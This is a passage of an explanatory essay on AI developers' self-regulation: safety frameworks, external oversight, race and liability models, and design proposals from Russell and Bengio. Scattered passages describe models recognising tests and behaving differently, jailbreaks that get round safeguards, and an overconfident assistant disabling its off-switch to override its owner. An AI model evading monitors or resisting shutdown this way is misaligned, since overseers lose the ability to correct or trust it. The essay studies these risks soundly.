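# Self-restraint and internal constraint as a safety strategy for AI developers, and its limits

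## What it means for an AI developer to constrain itself

The companies that build the most capable AI models also do most of the work of keeping them safe. They train a model to refuse certain requests, limit who may use it and for what, test it for dangerous abilities, and decide when to hold it back. An *internal constraint* is any safeguard that a developer designs, applies and can change by itself, whether in the model, in the software around it or in company rules. A developer exercises *self-restraint* when it uses this freedom to delay, limit or cancel a model's training, internal use or release. Some of these practices are becoming legal requirements under a few governments, but most of them are still voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from over 100 experts.

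### How developers make a model, and where the constraints sit

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result, called the base model, may contain a great deal of information about chemistry, but it has not been trained to be helpful or to refuse requests. Developers can intervene as early as pretraining by filtering the corpus, and Bengio and colleagues list examples containing dangerous knowledge among the material that filters can remove.

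Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves. Staff show it examples of good answers, ask people to rate its answers and reward the ones they prefer, or reward it automatically where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and code. The reward only approximates what the designers want, so a model can earn it without doing what they want. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent comes largely from this stage. Several companies write a behaviour specification, which sets out how the model should act in various situations, and use it to guide training and testing. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

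The model also needs a system around it, such as a chat window, web access, and perhaps tools that let it work as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with a browser or a command line. Here a developer can add safeguards that do not depend on the model behaving well. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, describes on its policy page four layers that it planned in October 2024. Access controls adjust the safeguards to the expected users. Separate machine-learning models, called classifiers, scan requests and answers while the answer is still appearing. A slower monitoring system rechecks the output for signs of misuse, and a rapid-response procedure patches newly found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The hope is that one layer will catch misuse that another misses.

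A company may use an AI system internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Constraints on internal use can be looser, because a filter on the public product need not apply to employees' tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says, in its recommendations for the whole industry, that once AI systems can automate the work of top research teams, a developer will probably need an internal usage policy with controls strong enough to bind its most privileged engineers and its chief executive.

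Usage constraints limit what customers may do with a model after its release. A usage policy forbids certain purposes, identity checks screen out some users, and the company closes accounts that break the rules. The company can also release the model in stages, starting with a small group. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can continue filtering, monitoring and patching indefinitely. If it publishes the weights, it gives up most of the other constraints, because it cannot take the weights back and anyone with a copy and some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests.

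Developers test a model internally at every stage. Some tests are fixed sets of questions or tasks; in others, a "red team" acts as an attacker and looks for flaws. Bengio and colleagues warn against reading much into a clean result, since red teams with little time or access often miss flaws. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and to behave differently when they do. The results go to a safety committee or similar panel, which advises the people in charge. Someone must then decide whether to proceed, and the developer's self-restraint depends on that decision.

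### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a company says what safeguards it will apply at given levels of dangerous capability. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the concept in 2023, and a company published the first such policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies. All of them describe safeguards for deployment, nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve also provide for revision, and Anthropic's policy went through five versions between late February and early July 2026.

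Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to apply a specified protection if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability. The developer makes this promise before it knows the test result and, ideally, before a launch date depends on that result. To work, the promise needs a capability threshold, a test for it, a required safeguard and a named person who decides.

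Heron is an invented model whose developer has copied its rules from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The rules set a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches this threshold if it can give a novice (someone with only a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

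Nobody can test that directly, because doing so would mean building a weapon. The company instead runs automated tests of related skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and decides in advance what score will count as a warning. Suppose that score is 70 per cent. The testers use a version of Heron that rarely refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, and it scores 78 per cent. (Heron and both scores are invented.) Under OpenAI's rules, even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out after the developer has finished testing.

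The scores go into a Capabilities Report for review by the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can find that Heron has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study with human experts or laboratory trials. Suppose it asks for the study, and the results support the scores. The *then* half of the commitment now applies: Heron needs stronger security around its weights, and safeguards against misuse before it goes to outside customers. Its developers write a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur, the safeguard against each route, the evidence that the safeguard works and the remaining risk. If red-teamers still get past Heron's refusals in an afternoon, the panel may recommend a narrower release, for instance to vetted laboratories only.

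The panel can only make recommendations, and the final decision belongs to OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person also appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and may decide without hearing from the panel. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

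If Heron had reached the higher threshold, "Critical", the rules would have required its maker to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Other companies halt development under a different condition. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Emirati company G42 restricts a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the required deployment safeguards, and pauses the model's further development if it cannot achieve the required security. Restricting deployment would not be enough in the second case, because the weights of an unreleased model can still be stolen.

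### Internal constraint and external oversight

External oversight means checking by a body that the developer does not control and that has access to the evidence. In its strong form, that body can also impose consequences. Many arrangements have only some of these features, so the label "independent" is not very informative on its own. One can distinguish these arrangements fairly well by asking who sets the standard, who measures, who decides and who can impose consequences.

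| | The company's private test | A test by an evaluator the company invited | An inspection that the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The company | Usually the company, though the evaluator may bring its own tests | The legislature or a regulator |
| Who measures? | Company staff | The evaluator, with whatever access the company grants | Inspectors, or the company under their review |
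| Who decides on release? | The company | The company | The regulator, if release needs its approval |
| Who can impose a consequence? | Only the company's own management and board | Nobody outside; the evaluator can publish, if its agreement allows | A regulator or court |

Inviting an outside evaluator (a *third-party evaluator*) changes little beyond the second row, but it may still matter a good deal, because an outsider can find problems that staff missed or preferred not to find. The company, however, decides whether to invite one. OpenAI commits to working with outside testers only if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic has moved some of this choice away from management. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance structure, has been able to request an outside review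 of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it picks. No invited reviewer, at any company, takes over the decision. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The right-hand column of the table describes an ideal type, which actual laws match only in part. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. China comes closest to requiring an inspection before release. Under rules from August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could sway or mobilise public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment. But the assessment mainly covers issues such as political content, discrimination and reliability, and gives much less attention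 to catastrophic risks.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can therefore act against a company that breaks its own rules, but the company still writes those rules and defines the thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice leaves developers a similar role. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. They define their own risk tiers, at least one of which must lie beyond the model's current capabilities.

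A legal duty can apply even when the company itself sets the standard, runs the test and makes the decision. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, but the policy states that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate.

### When safety enters the design

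The question of when safety enters the making of a model is separate from the question of who checks its developer, though people often confuse the two. Most current practice is *post-hoc alignment*, in which the model first acquires its abilities and the developer then makes it safe, mainly through post-training. *Safety pretraining* moves part of this work earlier by changing the pretraining data or objective so that the base model is already safer. A system that is *safe by design* goes further, with a structure or training objective meant to rule out dangerous behaviour from the start, as in the proposals of the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The distinction between making an existing model safe and building a safe one is loose, because filtering the pretraining data already builds in some safety, and a system designed to be safe may still need correction later.

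How a developer makes a system safe and who checks its work are separate questions. A company could build a system that is safe by design, show nobody the design or the test results, and ask the public to trust it. That would be pure internal constraint, however good the engineering. A company can also take an ordinary chatbot, made safe almost wholly in post-training, and submit it to a regulator, as providers in China already do. So proof that post-training is fragile would not show that developers are untrustworthy, and an honest developer could still be using a method that does not work. In practice, though, the questions affect each other. Outsiders could check a system more easily if its design had a property they could verify, and an inspector who can test only the finished model will learn little about what went into its pretraining.

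The evidence on both questions varies in kind and quality. Theoretical arguments can show what follows from a company's incentives or a training objective under certain assumptions, but they can't establish how strong an incentive is at a particular company. Controlled experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can train two models that differ in one respect and compare them. But the models are often smaller than the ones people worry about, and good behaviour on a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

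Studies that score companies' promises depend heavily on what the companies publish. They can catch vague thresholds and broken pledges (companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly), but a well-written framework doesn't prove that a company acts carefully. Case reports examine single events in more depth. One documented failure proves that a kind of failure can happen, but not how often, and the company involved has often supplied most of the facts. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of outcomes under different mixtures of self-policing and inspection, which AI does not yet have. How far those lessons transfer is uncertain, because engineers understand aircraft and reactors far better than anyone understands a large neural network, and aircraft and reactors cannot recognise that they are being tested.

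## Arguments from incentives, information and authority

The case against letting AI developers check themselves consists of several arguments, and a reader can reject some and still accept the others. Two are about incentives: a developer bears only part of the harm it might cause, and its rivals gain when it slows down. The rest are about who interprets the evidence, whether a company can hold itself to its commitments, and whether the decision should be the company's to make.

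### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose a developer has a model ready to sell and its safety staff ask for another month of testing. In this invented example, the delay would cost the company $1 billion and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to the world is $10 billion, ten times the cost of the delay. But if the company would bear only 5 per cent of the loss, through lawsuits, lost customers and a fall in its own value, its expected benefit from waiting is only $0.5 billion, so it releases the model. This can happen even if everyone at the company is careful and honest, and the managers agree with the safety staff about every number.

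Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In this example the company waits only if it would bear more than 10 per cent of the loss, because at 10 per cent its gain from waiting just equals the $1 billion cost. The best reply to this argument is that liability, reputation and staff pressure push the company's share above 10 per cent.

Liability law already applies to AI companies to some degree. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford draws on legal scholars who argue that courts could hold a developer liable for careless development or for weak safeguards against misuse. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that by autumn 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups was suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic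 harm. But a company cannot pay more than it has. One worth $500 billion could cover at most 5 per cent of a $10 trillion loss, even if a court ordered it to pay the full amount. Insurance could cover some of the rest, but Anthropic told prospective investors that it might not be able to insure itself adequately, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If the disaster kills everyone, no court will be left to award damages, so investors have no reason to price the risk in advance.

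AI companies share a reputation, which weakens each one's incentive to be careful. In the same filing Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but those rivals also bear part of the damage from its own carelessness.

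Staff can refuse work, resign or go public, and a company short of good researchers has to listen. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked them to resign. But if the people who care most about safety follow his advice, those who remain will be less inclined to press for a delay.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, opening at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion on the widest count of its shares. Its owners could therefore lose up to $2 trillion, or 20 per cent of the imagined $10 trillion, well above the 10 per cent at which waiting becomes worthwhile. By this reckoning, a listing at a high price makes a developer more careful because its owners have more to lose.

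A month's delay may also become more expensive, though. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is almost $6 billion a month. Its customers mostly pay by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. New models drive that use, and many of the largest customers have no long-term contract, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* in the Swedish newspaper Dagens PS. Older models would still earn money during a delay, so the cost would be well below $6 billion. But if the month cost $2 billion instead of $1 billion, the company would have to bear 20 per cent of the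 loss for waiting to be worthwhile, and its high valuation would no longer be enough to justify the delay.

Public shareholders cannot vote out a cautious management. The seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that some investors might value the shares lower for this. Management can still come under pressure from the share price. Employees own shares, and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. That gives them a direct interest in the next launch, although an employee who has sold shares can also better afford to resign.

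It is easier to check whether Anthropic could afford to delay a launch than whether it would. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. Its payments due within a year average about $17 billion a quarter, so it could cover such a delay several times over. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on listing day to take as long as necessary and not to bend to business pressure, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will otherwise slow down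 only if the whole industry does. The listing is too recent to show whether Amodei's promise or Mowshowitz's reading better predicts what Anthropic will do.

### Competition between developers

If Mowshowitz is right, the reason lies in the second argument about incentives. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It has four variables:

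- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, cutting corners does.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

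The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, so its expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. But disaster also becomes slightly more likely in the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

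This formula shows why more teams make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own lower standards, while the advantage it gets from lowering them stays the same.

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities also increases the risk. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. The second team can overtake only by accepting a safety level Δ lower than the leader's level, *s*. It then succeeds with probability *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. To stop the second team from trying, the leader has to lower its own safety until the two values are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*. With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader builds its AI with a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that did not know how close its rival was would have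 no reason to cut safety that much.

There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability and the weaker teams take the larger risks. With *µ* set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
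| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The pattern has exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. At *µ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five. When both *µ* and enmity are low, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge, though neither is ever safer than total ignorance in this model.

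The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for the AI industry. The winning team takes the risk even though a disaster would destroy everything it values and it cannot shift that loss onto others. So making developers pay in full for the harm they cause would solve the problem in the earlier example, but it would not by itself stop a race.

The argument depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that the winner takes all. The market for ordinary AI products has not worked that way so far. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to almost $17 billion, even though Mowshowitz thinks it struggled against OpenAI in those months. But Armstrong and colleagues had in mind the first AI powerful enough to transform the world, and developers may believe that such an AI is near. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals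 unless its AI systems help to build their successors.

The other assumption is that every safety measure slows development. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of *ai arms race*, objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. Amodei has made a commercial version of this argument, saying that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This is a good reply for failures that customers can notice. A business will pay for a model that does not delete its files, but it cannot detect a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe and has little reason to pay for it. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the market will reward safe systems, but also called the returns on safety work unclear, as Business Today reported in *‘Resist shutdown, conceal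 info’*.

The teams in the model also cannot make agreements, and no regulator oversees them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing on limits as ways to avoid the race. Their result about knowledge concerns what rivals know about one another's capabilities, so it is not an argument against inspection. An inspector who sees a company's test results but does not share them with competitors does not intensify the race.

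### Who holds the evidence, and how they read it

A developer has the training records, the internal test results and the logs of what its staff do with the model, and chooses how much of this to publish. Its managers stand to gain from the release they are judging. This can affect their judgment even if they hide nothing, because people tend to accept evidence easily when it supports a conclusion they want and to look hard for faults when it doesn't, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

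Bengio offers himself as an example. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he assumed that somebody would fix the dangers in time. He attributes this to love of the work and doesn't mention money. If he is right about his own case, taking away a manager's shares would not solve the problem, which can be as severe in an academic researcher as in a chief executive.

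Developers have the most room to interpret evidence in their own favor when it is ambiguous, and safety tests produce a lot of ambiguous evidence. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that possible evaluation awareness significantly limits its ability to judge how safe its models are. A team with a launch date will still tend to read a clean result as a sign of safety.

Developers' reasons for competing deserve the same suspicion. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes Anthropic's long-held view that leading on safety requires building advanced models, and Bengio complains that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. These beliefs are convenient for the people who hold them, but they could still be true. For example, researchers who want to know whether training can remove deception do need a model capable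 of deceiving. Bengio has an interest too, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops a different kind of AI, and wants the staff he addresses to join such projects.

The reply to the information argument is that outsiders know less and may judge worse. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and explains why disclosure alone is not enough. With a simple tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the obstacle is a trade secret, which a court could remove by ordering the company to publish the method. With the most capable models, even full access to the weights and training logs is not enough to establish what the model will do, because it may behave differently when tested. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges, model evaluators can show that a dangerous ability is present but cannot prove that it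 is absent.

Handing the evidence to an outside body would let someone who does not need the launch to go ahead judge the ambiguous cases, though it would not make the evidence any clearer. This helps only if the outsider has the access and skill to follow what the developer's staff did.

### Promises that their maker can rewrite

A company might answer these arguments by binding itself in advance with the if-then commitments in its frontier safety framework. Whether those commitments work depends on how easily the company can get out of them.

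The penalty for breaking a promise matters little if a developer can amend the promise at a lower cost. The developer in the earlier example gains $0.5 billion and loses $1 billion by waiting a month. If it has promised to wait, and breaking its word would cost it $0.8 billion in lost trust, shipping now costs it $1.3 billion in all, including the $0.5 billion gain it gives up. This is more than the $1 billion it loses by waiting, so it keeps the promise. But if it can also amend the policy that contains the promise, with a public explanation, for only $0.2 billion, then amending and shipping costs $0.7 billion. This is less than it loses by waiting, so it amends the policy and ships.

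Rost finds that nothing outside the companies makes it hard for them to amend their safety policies. When Anthropic revised its scaling policy in May 2025, no outside body could object or demand a justification. Wildeford likewise complains that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments in general for any reason, often without immediate consequences.

The companies reasonably answer that they must be able to revise their rules. A threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a test that nobody can replace soon becomes useless. But the need to revise a rule does not mean that the company that wrote it should approve the revision. Rost describes how the US Food and Drug Administration handles medical devices whose software keeps changing. The maker and the agency agree beforehand which changes are acceptable, and any other change needs a new review.

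A company can also make its promises harder to abandon by giving others a say in its decisions. Anthropic has done more of this than a bare policy would require. Sharma reports that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose the risk anyway. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust's terms must hold at least 10 per cent of a defined class of votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit, which probably means a stake worth many tens of billions of dollars at Anthropic's valuation. The only people with practical power to enforce the promise are therefore inside the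 company's own structure, although not all of them are managers.

### Whether the decision is the company's to make

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026) praised OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but objected that OpenAI was the one making it. Some of his reasons are about incentives: users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models, and trailing companies have even more to gain from ignoring safety concerns. His main claim is about authority. He argues that even if a private company decides well, it should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe for the public, and that governments should be able to assess models and refuse their release.

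Rost bases this claim on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, which requires that nobody hold unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. The test is whether those affected can challenge and override a decision. The power-holder's kindness makes no difference, just as a servant is not free merely because the master is in a good mood. On this view, a developer that makes every release decision correctly still dominates the people who would suffer from a wrong one.

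Non-domination is one of six standards that Rost applies. Voluntary commitments by leading developers fail four of them:

- legitimacy, because the companies define what safety means and no democratic body authorised them to
- accountability, because no independent body can get the facts, demand a justification and impose consequences
- non-domination
- institutional resilience, because nothing takes over if a company's internal safety governance breaks down

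He rates the commitments as strained on the remaining two, corrigibility and subsidiarity. Corrigibility here means that someone can correct or halt the system. The companies can do this themselves, but nobody can make them. Subsidiarity concerns whether authority sits at the right level of government. He also credits the companies with investing more in safety than any law required.

These ratings are the judgement of one person, Rost, who also devised the framework and asks for other raters to test it. He admits that his sample cannot separate the effect of very capable models from that of weak institutions. Much of the result also follows from the definitions, because a scheme in which companies govern themselves could hardly pass a test of whether outsiders can overrule them. The comparison with the other five arrangements is more informative. Four, including the European Union's AI Act,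 are strained on non-domination, and only medical device regulation does better. The UK's AI Security Institute, although a government body, fails on corrigibility because it cannot compel a developer to change or withhold a model.

One reader replied to Jackson that OpenAI made the model, so only OpenAI can decide not to release it. The reply has some merit, because a company imposes nothing on the public by withholding a product, but does by releasing a dangerous one. This makes the objection from authority much stronger against a company's sole power to release a model than against its power to withhold one. A law could require approval from both the company and a public body, so that either could stop a release. Jackson's proposal is compatible with such a law, under which companies could still restrain themselves.

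### The case for letting developers go first

Most of these arguments compare self-regulation with a competent outside authority, which may not exist. Developers employ the people who understand the models, and they can change a safeguard in days. A legislature takes far longer and may lock in the wrong rule. Wildeford points to the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and delayed clean-energy projects. He also notes that existing laws can still apply where there are no AI-specific rules. After a consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage voters, regulators imposed a $6 million fine under a 1991 law on automated calls.

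Wildeford's more original point is that voluntary practices make it easier to legislate. Companies try a safeguard, others copy it, and a legislature can then require something it knows is workable. He cites early aviation as a precedent. A practice can have legal force even before it is legislated, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent looks at what comparable companies do. A company that skips a precaution its competitors all take is therefore easier to sue. Safety frameworks went from the first voluntary policy to a legal requirement in California in less than two and a half years. That is quick for legislation, but Wildeford doubts that the process can keep up with AI, and he warns that it relies on learning from failures that society can survive.

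Another objection is that outside rules protect companies that are already large. Compliance has fixed costs. A bill of $20 million (an invented figure) would have been about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that took in $40 million. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. By autumn 2026 critics were accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of slowing AI progress, and Business Today ran a headline asking whether the motive was safety or market control.

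Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as California did. But the suspicion also counts against self-regulation. If voluntary practice becomes the legal standard, the companies large enough to set the practice have written the law. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the columnist Michael Hiltzik holds that the rules the big AI firms have proposed amount to self-regulation. In most cases of the race model, fewer teams mean less danger, so a rule that drove out small developers might make the race safer and still leave more power in the hands of companies that nobody outside can overrule. Someone who worries about both competition and domination has to decide which matters more.

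### What the arguments can establish without data

The two incentive arguments depend on the values assumed. If the developer bears 15 per cent of the loss instead of 5, it waits. In the race model, if *µ* is high enough and nobody knows any team's capability, every team chooses complete safety. The arguments show which quantities matter and the direction of their effects, but not how large those quantities are at OpenAI or Anthropic, or how often developers give in to the pressure. They also don't show that a developer will never give up a launch, and OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample.

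The information and revocability arguments need fewer numbers, since anyone can read a company's policy and see who may amend it. But a manager with a conflict of interest may still judge correctly, and a company may keep a promise it was free to drop, so judging how much damage these weaknesses do in practice requires records of how companies have acted.

Jackson's argument about authority is different because a perfect safety record would not refute it. It rests on a moral premise about who may expose the public to danger, and a list of incidents will not persuade a reader who rejects that premise. Data can still inform the choice of remedy, because a public body with the right to decide may lack the competence to decide well.

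## Arguments from design: correcting a finished model or building a safe one

Even a developer with no reason to cut corners could release a dangerous model if post-hoc alignment, the usual method of correcting a model after pretraining, did not work. Critics of this method argue that pretraining may give a model goals of its own, and that later training may teach it to hide those goals without removing them.

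### Russell's distinction

Stuart Russell (2024), in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, told safety researchers that the phrase "making AI safe" was a trap. The phrase implies that AI systems simply arrive, like an alien spaceship, and that somebody must then make them harmless. He wants the field to make safe AI instead, by building systems whose design rules out harm.

Russell's case against today's models starts with pretraining. The network learns to imitate people, and because people pursue goals, the simplest way to imitate them well probably involves something like those goals. He gives the example of chatbots that have urged users to marry them, a goal that is normal for people but deviant in a machine. Developers often object that they could not comply with a law demanding high confidence in a system's safety. Russell replies that this is because they chose a technology whose safety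 nobody can assert with such confidence. He compares them to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. When the regulator points out that the birds eat the passengers, the industry successfully lobbies to abolish the safety rules.

The spaceship comparison makes developers seem more helpless than they are. They choose the training data and the objective, can inspect every weight, and can start again. But the comparison is fair in that they cannot tell from a model's weights what it will do.

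### Why an uncertain machine would leave its off-switch alone

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. Such a machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach its objective once it is off. This is true even if the designers described the objective badly, which Russell thinks is almost certain once the machine leaves the laboratory. He would rather build machines that pursue what people want without being certain what that is. Such a machine starts with probabilities over a person's preferences and revises those probabilities as it observes what the person does, requests and forbids. Researchers call this an assistance game.

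Russell reports that a machine in this position has an incentive to let people switch it off, or at least no incentive to prevent it. Suppose an AI assistant plans to move a company's database to a new server. The move is worth 10 to the owner if it suits her and −10 if it does not, and the assistant puts the chance that it suits her at 60 per cent. The expected value to her is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 if the assistant goes ahead without asking, and 0 if it switches itself off. If it announces the plan and leaves her free to switch it off, she allows a good move and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The assistant asks because its only aim is to maximise the value to her.

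The answer can change if the assistant becomes more confident or the owner makes mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the move suits her and *e* the chance that she decides wrongly. Going ahead is worth 10(2*p* − 1), and asking is worth 10(*p* − *e*).

| Chance that the move suits her | Go ahead without asking | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
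| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Asking is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, when the owner is less likely to be wrong than the assistant. At 95 per cent confidence, with an owner who errs 10 per cent of the time, the assistant does best by going ahead and, if necessary, disabling the switch. This is defensible if the 95 per cent is accurate, but dangerous if the assistant is confident and mistaken. At 99 per cent confidence, it would override an owner who errs more than once in a hundred decisions, even when she is right. So the design is safe only if the assistant's estimate of its own uncertainty is accurate, and designers can get that wrong just as they can get a fixed objective wrong.

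Russell lists other open problems. People's actions do not always reveal what they want, and a machine that took every chess move as deliberate would conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine could change them to make them easier to satisfy. By July 2024 researchers had an assistance-game system that could help a player build things in Minecraft, but Russell said no such system was ready to replace ChatGPT or Gemini.

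It is also unclear how a developer would build this uncertainty into a large language model, which has no line of code stating its objective. If the developer had to train it in with examples and rewards, critics could question whether the training had worked, as they do with post-training.

### Scientist AI: "someone claimed X" and "X is true"

Russell's machine still acts in the world, whereas Yoshua Bengio wants the core of an AI system to be a predictor that answers questions and has no goals. In a November 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he compares current models to motorists who gain by arriving early and have only speed detectors to restrain them. Such motorists learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and clever ones might hack the detectors. He says that models already behave like the motorists who slow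 down only at detectors when they recognise a test. He contrasts them with a driver who believes that God is watching and so behaves well everywhere.

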